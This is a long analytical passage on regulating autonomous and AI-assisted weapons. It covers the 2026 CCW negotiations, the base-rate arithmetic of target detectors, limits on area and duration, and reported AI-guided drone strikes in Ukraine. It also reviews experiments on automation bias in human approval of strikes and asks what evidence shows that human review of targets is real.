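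A draft from a few days earlier shows what such a requirement could involve. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, summarises the draft's paragraph 36. That paragraph called for oversight by a responsible chain of command and for limits on scale, target type, time, space and the number of engagements. Only a human would be allowed to change the weapon's targets or mission, and people would have to be able to deactivate or neutralise it.

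Some of this may have been changed or removed. Austria's delegate told the September meeting that a few delegations had insisted on late changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed.

If paragraph 36 became binding as drafted, it would probably prohibit the munition, because nobody can call it back. The paragraph wouldn't cover the detector on the analyst's screen. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft from the previous December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Even a strict treaty based on that description would leave most decision-support software to the general law of war.

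### The October vote and the November conference

On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Mexican newspaper Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* lists five votes against, from the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. Nine states abstained, including China. A similar resolution won 156 votes in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), but it asked states only to finish the draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". Assembly resolutions like these are recommendations, so neither one legally binds any state's military.

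The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, could have started the negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed this. The United States had suggested a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, while campaigners and the ICRC wanted an agreement within one year.

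The United States and Russia opposed a commitment to binding rules. Israel did too, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia's procedural objections also forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president said some delegations wouldn't accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate.

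The states finally agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. Anews reports that the expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, and that a binding protocol remains possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The difference between "elaborate" and "negotiate" matters because states could spend the two years writing detailed rules and then adopt them only as advice. A government's army has no new treaty duties until the states adopt a protocol and that government ratifies it.

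Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of its members can agree to convene a conference to negotiate a treaty without consensus, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). The campaign says this takes 65 states and counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules. A majority could well produce a treaty this way, but it couldn't force the United States or Russia to join.

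The major powers haven't consistently supported non-binding declarations either. At a 2024 summit on responsible military AI in Seoul, over 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit, in Spain, signed its text, and that the United States and China were among those that refused.

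### Whether existing law is enough

According to the Lieber Institute, American delegates make three arguments at every session. They say that existing law already requires human judgment about distinction, proportionality and precautions, that fixed standards of control could put armed forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them, and that commanders, operators and those who approve weapons remain accountable without a new treaty. In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Russia told the September meeting that human control is important but that each state should decide what form it takes.

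The first argument is partly right, because the general law of war probably forbids the launch over the town. But that law leaves the army to decide whether its own launch is legal. Its commanders might argue that traffic was light that day, or that the military vehicles were important enough to justify the risk. A treaty that required a means of recall would make those arguments irrelevant. Austria made a broader version of this point in September, when it warned that a patchwork of national interpretations could undermine the law.

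The worry that enemies will ignore the rules is harder to answer, particularly if a treaty binds only states that were already careful. It is a stronger argument against a treaty that the major military powers stay out of than against one they all join. Existing law can punish an officer after an unlawful strike, but only if investigators can show what the officer knew. Limits on area and duration would apply before launch, whatever the officer believed about the detector.

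For now, the law that applies to a supplier's customer depends on which treaties the customer's government has joined and how its lawyers interpret them. A supplier that agrees to "all lawful purposes" in its contract is largely accepting those lawyers' interpretation.

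## Setting limits on the weapon itself

Nobody can call the invented army's munition back, but the army can decide much of what it does in advance. Engineers and commanders can limit what kinds of object it attacks, where and for how long it searches, and how many attacks it makes. They can also build in ways for it to stop. The ICRC's criteria and the UN expert group's draft both rely on limits like these. How well the limits work depends heavily on what is in front of the weapon's camera.

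### Why half the flagged vehicles are civilian

Over the town, the detector flags an average of 9.5 of the 10 military vehicles (95%) and 10 of the 500 civilian ones (2%), so only 49% of the vehicles it flags are military. Its error rate on civilian vehicles is low, but there are 50 times as many of them as military vehicles, so it flags about as many civilian vehicles as military ones.

Suppose the navy has a version trained on ships, with the same error rates, and uses it over a stretch of open sea with 10 warships and 5 civilian vessels. On average, it flags 9.5 warships and 0.1 civilian vessels, so 99% of the vessels it flags are warships. The table adds two variations on the town.

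| Setting | Military objects flagged | Civilian objects flagged | Share of flags that are military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| Town, with the false-alarm rate halved to 1% | 9.5 | 5 | 66% |
| Town, after 8 of the 10 military vehicles have left | 1.9 | 10 | 16% |
| Open sea | 9.5 | 0.1 | 99% |

For the system to do as well over the town as at sea, the supplier would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.02%, a hundredfold improvement. Even halving the rate would be a respectable achievement, and a third of the flagged vehicles would still be civilian. The setting can matter far more than the model. A supplier who quotes only the two percentages leaves out the base rate, which is the share of military objects among everything in view, and may not know what it is.

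The figure for the sea also depends on the warships being there. If they have sailed away, every vessel the model flags is civilian.

### Limits on targets, area, time and number

Engineers can restrict the munition to certain types of target by switching off the other categories that the model recognises, or by requiring a second signal such as the emissions of a military radar. Suppose that four of the ten military vehicles are tanks, and that a tanks-only setting still finds 95% of them but flags just 0.2% of civilian vehicles, because few cars look like tanks. It would flag 3.8 tanks and one civilian vehicle, so 79% of the vehicles it flagged would be tanks. But the army would have to let the other six military vehicles go. The limit also depends on the same error-prone model, since the software counts as a "tank" whatever matches the pattern the model learned from its training pictures.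 Even a model that recognises tanks perfectly may fail to detect that a crew is trying to surrender.

Under a limit on area, the weapon compares its position with a boundary and doesn't attack outside it. This prevents it from wandering into traffic, and a well-chosen boundary also raises the base rate, the share of vehicles that are military. If the army draws one around a depot at the edge of the town, where eight of the military vehicles stand among 20 civilian ones, the model flags on average 7.6 military vehicles and 0.4 civilian ones, so 95% of its nominations are right.

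The boundary fails if the weapon can't determine its position. Satellite navigation is easy to disrupt, and International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes the V2U, a Russian drone that instead navigates by comparing live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia chose this method because Ukrainian jamming had made GPS unreliable. An area limit on such a drone would also depend on image recognition, which could fail if snow or shelling changed the ground enough.

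A time limit is probably the most dependable of the four because it needs only a clock. It stops the weapon from acting on old information, such as a count of military vehicles that have since driven off. It also gives the weapon fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose the munition searches a desert where the tanks have left but five civilian lorries remain, and its model has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging a lorry each time it looks at one. If it looks at each lorry once, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. If it looks at each lorry ten times and the errors are independent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The true figure would lie somewhere in between, because a lorry that looks harmless on one pass usually looks harmless on the next. A time limit can't prevent the surroundings from changing while the weapon is active. For example, a school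 could let its pupils out within any limit that leaves the weapon useful.

The army can also cap the number of attacks allowed before someone has to give a new order. A cap matters most when errors repeat. A model that mistakes one kind of bus for a troop carrier will probably make the same mistake about every such bus, and so will every other munition that runs the same model. The cap limits the damage but doesn't make any single attack more accurate. Each munition in the example can strike only once, but if the army launches five over the town, they will hit two or three civilian vehicles on average. To be useful, a cap therefore has to apply to the whole group.

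### Why field results differ from test results

All these calculations assume that the model performs in the field as it did in testing, which it often won't. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes "brittleness", the often rapid decline in a model's performance outside the conditions of its training data. The differences that cause it may seem irrelevant to a person. In the paper's illustrative example, a targeting model trained on forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

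Adding deserts to the training data doesn't fully solve the problem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that developers who keep adjusting a model until it does well at one test site can fit it too closely to that site. A weapon trained on many landscapes but field-tested only in temperate Europe may do worse in the tropics, and nobody may notice until someone uses it there.

Good data from wars are also scarce. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey argue in Asia Times that the available data are almost always insufficient for settings as changeable as armed conflicts. Ukraine has more than most countries. Antena 3's *Războiul viitorului* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, offered partners millions of labelled frames from thousands of combat missions to train their models. The frames should help a great deal with identifying Russian vehicles in Ukrainian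 fields, but less with identifying another army's vehicles in a different climate.

Damage makes the detector less accurate, but testers can at least simulate the damage. If dust and a cracked lens cut the detector's hit rate to 60% and raise its false-alarm rate to 6%, it flags 6 military vehicles and 30 civilian ones in the town.

Enemies are harder to imitate because they deliberately look for the model's mistakes. They might set out 20 inflatable tanks. If the model flags 19 of them, only a quarter of all the objects it flags are real military vehicles. The decoys mostly waste munitions, but other tricks put civilians at risk, such as hiding army trucks under the bodywork of delivery vans. Once the army retrains the model to catch the fake vans, it may start flagging real ones. An average error rate is a poor guide here, because an enemy who finds out that the model has learned to look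 for dirt tracks can park all ten vehicles on asphalt.

### What a test can establish

Testers can estimate a model's error rate from a sample of objects, and a larger sample gives a more precise estimate. Suppose the 2% figure comes from a test in which the model wrongly flagged 10 of 500 civilian vehicles. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate then runs from about 1% to about 3.6%. Over the town, the model would wrongly flag between 5 and 18 civilian vehicles on average, a range that the supplier's single figure doesn't show.

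Demonstrating a very low error rate takes many trials. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/n. To show a false-alarm rate below 0.02%, the level the town requires, they would need to test about 15,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm. The trials have to be independent, so 15,000 pictures of the same 50 cars would not be enough.

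Even a huge test supports conclusions only about conditions like those in the test. Engineers can often use a conventional mechanism's design to predict how it will behave between the cases they tested. A learned model uses patterns learned from data, and its developers may not know which ones. Testers can compare two versions of the model, find some of its weaknesses and estimate its error rates in a known setting, but they can't show that no serious weakness remains or predict how well it will handle a trick that no enemy has tried yet.

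Timers, attack counters and simple boundaries are much easier to check than the model's judgement, because engineers write their rules explicitly. This is a good argument for relying on them more heavily. The army could trust a ten-minute limit after modest testing, even if it had doubts about everything the detector reported in that time.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that no binding standards govern how states validate military AI, and that existing certification procedures were designed for conventional systems and include few measures suited to machine learning. They propose extra scrutiny for any system that needs machine learning to function, carries risks such as misidentification in unfamiliar places, and contributes to decisions about lethal force, whether or not a person oversees it. This would cover target-detection software used by an analyst as well as the same software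 built into a munition. That seems right, since the model makes the same errors in both. But Schwarz and Dorsey point out that accuracy alone doesn't determine whether an attack is lawful. Even a perfect detector wouldn't establish whether destroying one lorry justified the expected harm to people nearby.

### Stopping a weapon after launch

The army could add a radio link to the munition so that an operator can abort the attack. An abort command can prevent a strike that no preset limit would have stopped, for example if a bus pulls up beside the target. It requires a working link, an operator who is watching, and enough time to abort after the mistake becomes visible.

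A self-deactivating weapon disarms itself, returns or crashes somewhere harmless when it meets a condition that engineers set beforehand, such as the end of its search time. Because this needs no communications link, it can protect people from a weapon that nobody is watching, but only in circumstances the engineers foresaw. The mechanism can also fail and leave live explosives on the ground. States have limited such failures for some landmines, but no similar rules exist for loitering munitions. The CCW's 1996 rules require at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. They also require a backup mechanism, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

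Designers also have to decide what the weapon does when it loses its link to the operator. If it aborts its attack, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, but if it continues, the operator can no longer call it off.

### How jamming pushes drones towards autonomy

This choice comes up constantly in Ukraine. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching its video feed, which travels by radio. As the drone approaches a defended target, a jammer can block the signal, and the drone must complete the attack on its own or fail. Pilots have also become prime targets, which gives armies another reason to want drones that need less piloting.

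Some ways of getting round jamming leave the pilot in charge. The New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) mentions drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so need no radio. Others fly to preset coordinates, which works only if the target doesn't move.

Another solution is to let the drone steer itself through the "last mile" after a pilot has chosen the target. According to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, the Bumblebee, from a venture backed by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, can still hit the target someone has pointed it at if heavy jamming cuts off its pilot. Start-ups sell modules that add AI functions to cheap drones. Air defence works similarly. In Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*, Fedorov claims that one interceptor system automates 95% of the process,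 but an operator still selects the incoming drone and orders the strike.

Letting a drone guide itself onto a target that a person has chosen removes much less human control than it might seem. The person looked at a particular object and decided to attack it only seconds before the drone hits. The pilot cannot abort during those seconds, much as an artillery crew cannot after firing. The main new risk is that the drone's lock slips from the chosen vehicle to a similar one nearby.

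Letting the drone select its own target is a much bigger step, because no person has looked at the object it will hit. Jamming can create pressure for this as well. If the jammer cuts the video before the pilot has found anything to attack, guidance doesn't help, and the drone must search for a target itself or be wasted. Little more technology is needed, since the same camera and computer can both guide the drone and select its target. In *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, Smith thinks that the gap between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons is narrower than most policymakers have wanted to admit.

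Most AI in Ukrainian weapons is still far from selecting targets. Dnes.bg's *Настъпват роботите-убийци*, a Bulgarian account of New York Times reporting from the spring of 2026, says the use of AI in weapons is at a very early stage and helps most with spotting objects, such as a camouflaged tank in a forest. But Russia and Ukraine are both testing drones that choose their own targets.

Some experts welcome this because, as Kramer reports, they argue that weapons with AI are safer than unguided bombs and shells, which fall without reacting to what is below. This is a fair point if the army would otherwise have shelled the town. But if the army would otherwise have held its fire, a weapon that seems discriminating enough to use there may put more civilians in danger.

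### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators and military officials told Kramer that the drone's operators had programmed it to fly to the station, and that it chose its exact target there by itself, most likely propane tanks. A CSIS researcher said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with this kind of targeting system killing civilians.

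Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that the group of about six that included the fatal one transmitted no radio signals. Investigators found Jetson Orin minicomputers, made by the American company Nvidia, inside the drones. The minicomputer in the drone that struck the city wasn't encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its stored terrain images and code, which they said showed the kinds of objects it had been trained to attack.

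There is strong evidence that Russia is putting vision computers into these drones. Reporters photographed the modules in two unexploded drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Whether the fatal drone selected its own target is less certain. A drone flying to preset coordinates wouldn't need an antenna either, and it might use a minicomputer only for navigation. The code would settle the question, but the public has only the Ukrainian officials' description of it, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone doesn't appear in the Times article.

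If the officials are right, people had limited this drone quite tightly, to one petrol station and a few kinds of object. These limits did nothing about the wall, and they protected nobody, because the operators had aimed the drone at a civilian place. Limits help people foresee what a weapon will do, but they can't make an unlawful target lawful.

### The claim of a "Terminator mode"

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), published in August, discusses a claim that Ukrainian drones received full authority "to select, strike, and kill targets without any human oversight". The claim first appeared on 10 June in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), and concerns a test that reportedly took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. Kyiv hasn't confirmed the claim, which comes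 from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer.

РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"*, a Ukrainian news report, gives more detail. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, then switched to an AI mode called "Terminator" to search a set area and attack what they found. They sent back no video, but reconnaissance drones with human pilots later filmed a wrecked truck and the bodies of several soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) puts the number killed at two.

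Even if all of this happened, the footage shows only the aftermath, so it can't show what the drones recognised before they attacked or rule out that something else in the battle killed the soldiers. Accounts of the instructions also differ. *Line Crossed?* says the drones were to destroy everything they encountered, whereas РБК-Україна writes of enemy objects. If the order was to destroy everything, other people's safety depended almost entirely on the boundary of the area. That might be enough on a stretch of front with no civilians, but it wouldn't protect Ukrainian soldiers who had advanced into the area. Kokhanovskyy himself calls the test a single experiment that the army didn't adopt for wider use.

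Ukraine's official position is stricter than its practice. РБК-Україна reports that the government bans AI in the final stage of intercepting and destroying a target. Read literally, the ban would outlaw the interceptors that Fedorov advertised, so officials presumably mean that a person must decide to strike. But Meduza reports that Fedorov has said Ukraine is testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently.

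Kokhanovskyy's current company, Aero Center, is building an air-defence system called ALITA in which an operator would give the final command for each strike. Its 64 interceptors would take off automatically when they detect a threat and fly at up to 450 kilometres an hour. Two people would run the whole battery.

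## Testing whether the person approving can really decide

A final command from an operator, as planned for ALITA, adds little control unless the operator can really decide. In the invented army, an officer who reviews the vehicles flagged over the town should refuse about half, because about half are civilian. Many things can prevent those refusals even when the officer has full authority to make them.

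### How approval becomes empty

One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice, such as by approving a strike on a delivery van because the software labels it a troop carrier. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alert, such as when an officer overlooks an ambulance parked beside a target because nothing on the screen marks it.

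Even a sceptical officer needs time to check and an independent source to check against. If everything on the screen comes from the same system, the officer has no such source. People far up the chain of command can face the same problem. The NZ Herald reports that senior Israeli leaders received intelligence reports with no indication of how the intelligence had originated, so they couldn't tell how much of it to question.

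Officers may also lose the skill they need to spot the software's mistakes. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that AI will handle technical detail and leave people more time for larger questions, such as whether an attack is lawful. But an officer who no longer practises telling a troop carrier from a lorry will find it harder to notice when the software confuses the two.

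Pressure to approve can also come from above. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether officers treat judgment as a duty or as friction. If commanders praise a cell for the number of targets it clears, its members will learn to approve quickly, whatever they think of the software. The article distinguishes this pressure from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one. A hurried workflow can remove the other options before the commander sees them, and scepticism about the recommendation will not restore them.

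People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting sound advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Distrust of the software therefore protects civilians when it wrongly recommends an attack, but can kill them when it correctly advises against one.

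### The aircraft experiments

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a national-security task. It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person looked at ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave advice that was right or wrong at random. The participant could then keep or change the first answer.

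People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. People seem to become more trusting of AI with a little knowledge and more careful with a lot. These rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on AI rather than automation bias alone.

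Horowitz and Kahn's own later work casts doubt on their justification for testing the general public, which was that there was no reason to think military personnel would do this task differently. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians.

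Training may explain the gap, as the researchers suggest, but other differences between the groups might too. The civilians identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, while the cadets got 77%, so the civilians had more reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores but couldn't do the same for the three years between the surveys. The civilians answered in 2022, and the researchers accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI comes from exposure since then. The cadets were also volunteers who earned a small course credit, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

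Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably much too high. For the cadets, it is a share of 516 rounds. There were 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and if four-ninths of those rounds came with AI advice, the total would be about 524. The 516 therefore seem to be nearly all the easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which cadets kept a right answer after the AI agreed with it, which isn't aversion.

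The West Point result is mildly encouraging for combat. It shows that future officers can resist bad advice when they can see the evidence themselves, have a few seconds to look, and face no consequences. The study didn't test for errors of omission, because its design gave participants no chance to make them.

### When people can't check the advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference. In their first experiment, 135 people played drone operators. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to identify it from memory as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant then chose again and decided whether to fire a missile.

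When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. Nearly everyone who heard the robot agree kept their original answer and became more confident in it, although the agreement was worthless. In a larger online experiment, the reversal rate was 67.3%, according to the Houston Herald.

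The participants' deference was understandable. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but nobody told them its advice was random, and they couldn't look at the symbol again. Those who reversed their answers had initially been less sure of them. Holbrook and colleagues say they didn't intend the task to model real military targeting. The task is closer to the situation of an officer who has only a fading memory of the video and a confident label from the software.

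*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues in Australia, found almost the opposite. Trainee officers watched 20-second clips of a person who pulled out either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera, and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried a correct AI label, some an incorrect one and some none. The labels made no statistically significant difference for the 54 trainees in the first round. The researchers suspected that the clips had been too easy, so they darkened and blurred them for a second group of 27. Overall accuracy fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

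With so few people, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect. The trainees had ample time, weren't tired and saw similar clips repeatedly. In a separate article for the Australian Army Research Centre, the researchers warn that it would be hasty to conclude that AI labels will have no effect in real battle.

The most likely reason the robot and clip studies had different results is that the trainees could watch the person's hands for most of 20 seconds, while the robot's partners had only their memories. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, but the explanation also fits the West Point result. If it is right, adding a human approver does little good unless that person has evidence to compare with the machine's answer.

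### A replica of a real targeting system

The experiments closest to actual practice are in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross. They built a replica of an AI decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was largest for strikes with high collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

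This seriously challenges the common assumption that soldiers will defer to AI. Shereshevsky has some reason to complain that legal scholars have repeated that assumption without testing it. But showing that people trusted the software less than they trusted human officers doesn't establish how often they would catch its mistakes. An officer could be slightly warier of AI than of a colleague and still approve most of the civilian vehicles that the detector flags. People may also be more careful in an experiment than after weeks of war, and Shereshevsky himself calls it a single study with clear limitations.

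According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Less aversion is an improvement only if the recommendations are good. Over the town, half of them are wrong, so an explanation that made officers more willing to approve would do harm unless it also helped them spot the bad ones.

None of these experiments put people through a long shift with hundreds of decisions. The aircraft and robot studies also made people answer before they received any advice, whereas an analyst using Maven may see the yellow box and the vehicle at once. Where the researchers set the accuracy of the advice, it was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is constantly accurate than when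 its accuracy varies. The risk of complacency may therefore be greater with the ship detector, whose flags are right 99% of the time.

### The time budget

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes US admiral Brad Cooper, who promised in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI can turn work that used to take hours or days into seconds. Both statements may be true, but how much the human decision means depends on how much time the person has to make it.

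Suppose the invented army expands its operation until the detector nominates 1,000 vehicles a day. This is roughly the rate at which the United States says AI helped it generate targets in Iran, according to Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*. The army has ten reviewers, each of whom works a 12-hour shift:

10 reviewers × 12 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 nominations = 432 seconds each

That is a little over seven minutes. If reviewers spent only 20 seconds on each nomination, a figure that appears in disputed reports about Gaza, one of the ten could clear all 1,000 in about five and a half hours. An army with ten reviewers therefore can't blame 20-second reviews on a shortage of staff. Either it has told its reviewers to hurry, or they see no point in looking for longer.

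Reviewers also have less time than the average during busy periods. Covering the whole day leaves only five of the ten on duty at once. If 300 nominations arrive in one hour, those five can spend an average of only 60 seconds on each, even without breaks. A careful review of the day's 1,000 nominations, with an officer studying fresh video for ten minutes on each, would take 14 reviewers. If a colleague also spent ten minutes on each, the army would need 28.

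If the mix of vehicles is the same as over the town, 513 of the 1,000 nominations are false. A reviewer who catches 90% of these still approves about 51 attacks on civilian vehicles every day. One who catches half approves about 256. Ninety per cent would be an excellent score in most of the experiments, so even good reviewing lets through too many attacks on civilians when a system produces this many false nominations. The army has to reduce the number of false nominations before they reach a reviewer, for example by setting tighter boundaries and target types on the system itself.

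### Remedies and their evidence

The best-supported remedy is to give reviewers a separate source of information, such as video from another aircraft or a report from someone on the ground. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people question the output and verify it independently. The contrast between the robot and the Australian clips also supports this. A second model trained on the same pictures would add little because it would not be an independent source. Checking a separate source would also quickly use up the 432 seconds.

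An army could also plant false targets among the real nominations, with a safeguard to ensure that nobody can attack them. Because it would know which targets were false, it could measure how many its reviewers catch. This may also keep reviewers alert, because Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people check more when a system's accuracy varies. But it could make reviewers distrust the system too much. Many of the Australian trainees said that once they had seen the AI make a mistake, they stopped trusting it, even when its later labels were correct. No experiment described here tested planted targets in military work, so the case for using them to measure how well reviewers check is stronger than the case for using them to improve it.

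The test also needs many planted targets. If reviewers catch 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 68% to 99%. If they catch 90 of 100, it narrows to between about 82% and 95%. Crude planted targets will make every reviewer's catch rate look higher than it is.

Adding a second reviewer would let only about 128 of the 513 false nominations through if each person caught half of them and their mistakes were independent. But their mistakes probably won't be independent if they look at the same image with the same label, especially if the second person knows that the first has approved. Holbrook and colleagues' participants grew more confident when a robot agreed with them at random, and a colleague's approval could easily have a similar effect. The second reviewer should therefore decide without seeing the first decision. None of the experiments tested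 such pairs. With the same ten staff, adding a second reviewer also halves the time for each review to 216 seconds, and it stops more attacks on real military vehicles, because either person can refuse.

The evidence on displaying uncertainty is mixed. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that their adviser had undergone extensive testing as when told that it was still being tested. Matched civilians hardly responded. This suggests that trained people can use information about reliability, although a general description of the adviser isn't the same as a score for each target. Kahn and colleagues also warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The number displayed must also be relevant to the place where the system is used. Over the town, a label showing the model's 95% detection rate would badly mislead an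 officer, since only 49% of the flags are right.

The army could instead cap the number of nominations. If it wanted ten minutes for each and had ten reviewers, it could allow 720 a day. No experiment described here tested whether caps improve decisions, and reviewers might spend the extra time waiting. But a cap is the only one of these remedies that deals directly with volume, and there is another argument for it. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany point out that the law permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, and that armies have often held back partly because they couldn't find or attack everything. In Shereshevsky's illustration, people might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, so destruction could grow enormously even if every approval were correct. He presents this as theory, not as an empirical finding, and instead of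 a cap he discusses a stricter proportionality rule, under which AI-assisted strikes that harm civilians might be allowed only against high-value targets.

### What an assessor should ask for

Anyone judging a claim that "a human approves every strike" should ask how long reviews take, how often reviewers refuse, and how many approved targets turn out to be wrong.

The assessor needs the spread of review times as well as the average. An average of seven minutes could come from careful work on every vehicle, or from a few long discussions and hundreds of glances. It also helps to know whether reviewers opened the other evidence during that time. Very short reviews are strong evidence that approval is a formality, but long ones prove little, since an officer can look at a useless image for seven minutes.

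Rejection rates are harder to interpret than they seem. The table shows four ways of handling the 1,000 nominations. The reviewers who catch half or 90% of the civilian vehicles are assumed to approve every military one.

| Reviewer | Rejection rate | Civilian vehicles approved | Military vehicles approved | Share of approvals that are civilian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 513 | 487 | 51% |
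| Catches half of the civilian vehicles | 26% | 256 | 487 | 34% |
| Catches 90% of the civilian vehicles | 46% | 51 | 487 | 10% |
| Rejects 46% at random | 46% | 277 | 263 | 51% |

A rejection rate near zero over the town would show that nobody was really reviewing the nominations, but at sea it might be proper, because nearly all the nominations there are correct. The last two reviewers reject the same share of nominations, yet one is very good and the other does no better than chance. The assessor therefore has to compare the rejection rate with the share of nominations that are false.

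The error rate among approved targets matters most and is the hardest to measure. Someone outside the targeting cell has to recheck a random sample of approvals with better evidence, preferably before the attack. Checking afterwards is less reliable, because a burnt-out vehicle may be impossible to identify and staff may fall back on the original label. If the recheck finds 10 errors in 100 approvals, the true rate probably lies between 5% and 18%. The recheck should also cover some rejected nominations, or the army won't find out how often its reviewers reject correct ones.

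Australia's main targeting doctrine sets no standard for a soldier who acts on an AI-derived recommendation, according to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication. Without such a standard, a soldier who spends 20 seconds reviewing a target may not be disobeying any instruction.

Shoker and Dorsey argue that testers should evaluate the model, the interface, the people, the command structure and the tempo together, because a model that does well in a static test may do much worse in a hurried targeting cell. These three figures may also change with the pace of work. An exercise with ten nominations an hour reveals little about a night with 300, so the assessor should ask for all three from the busiest hours of real operations, or from an exercise that runs at the same pace.

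## What wartime cases show about human approval

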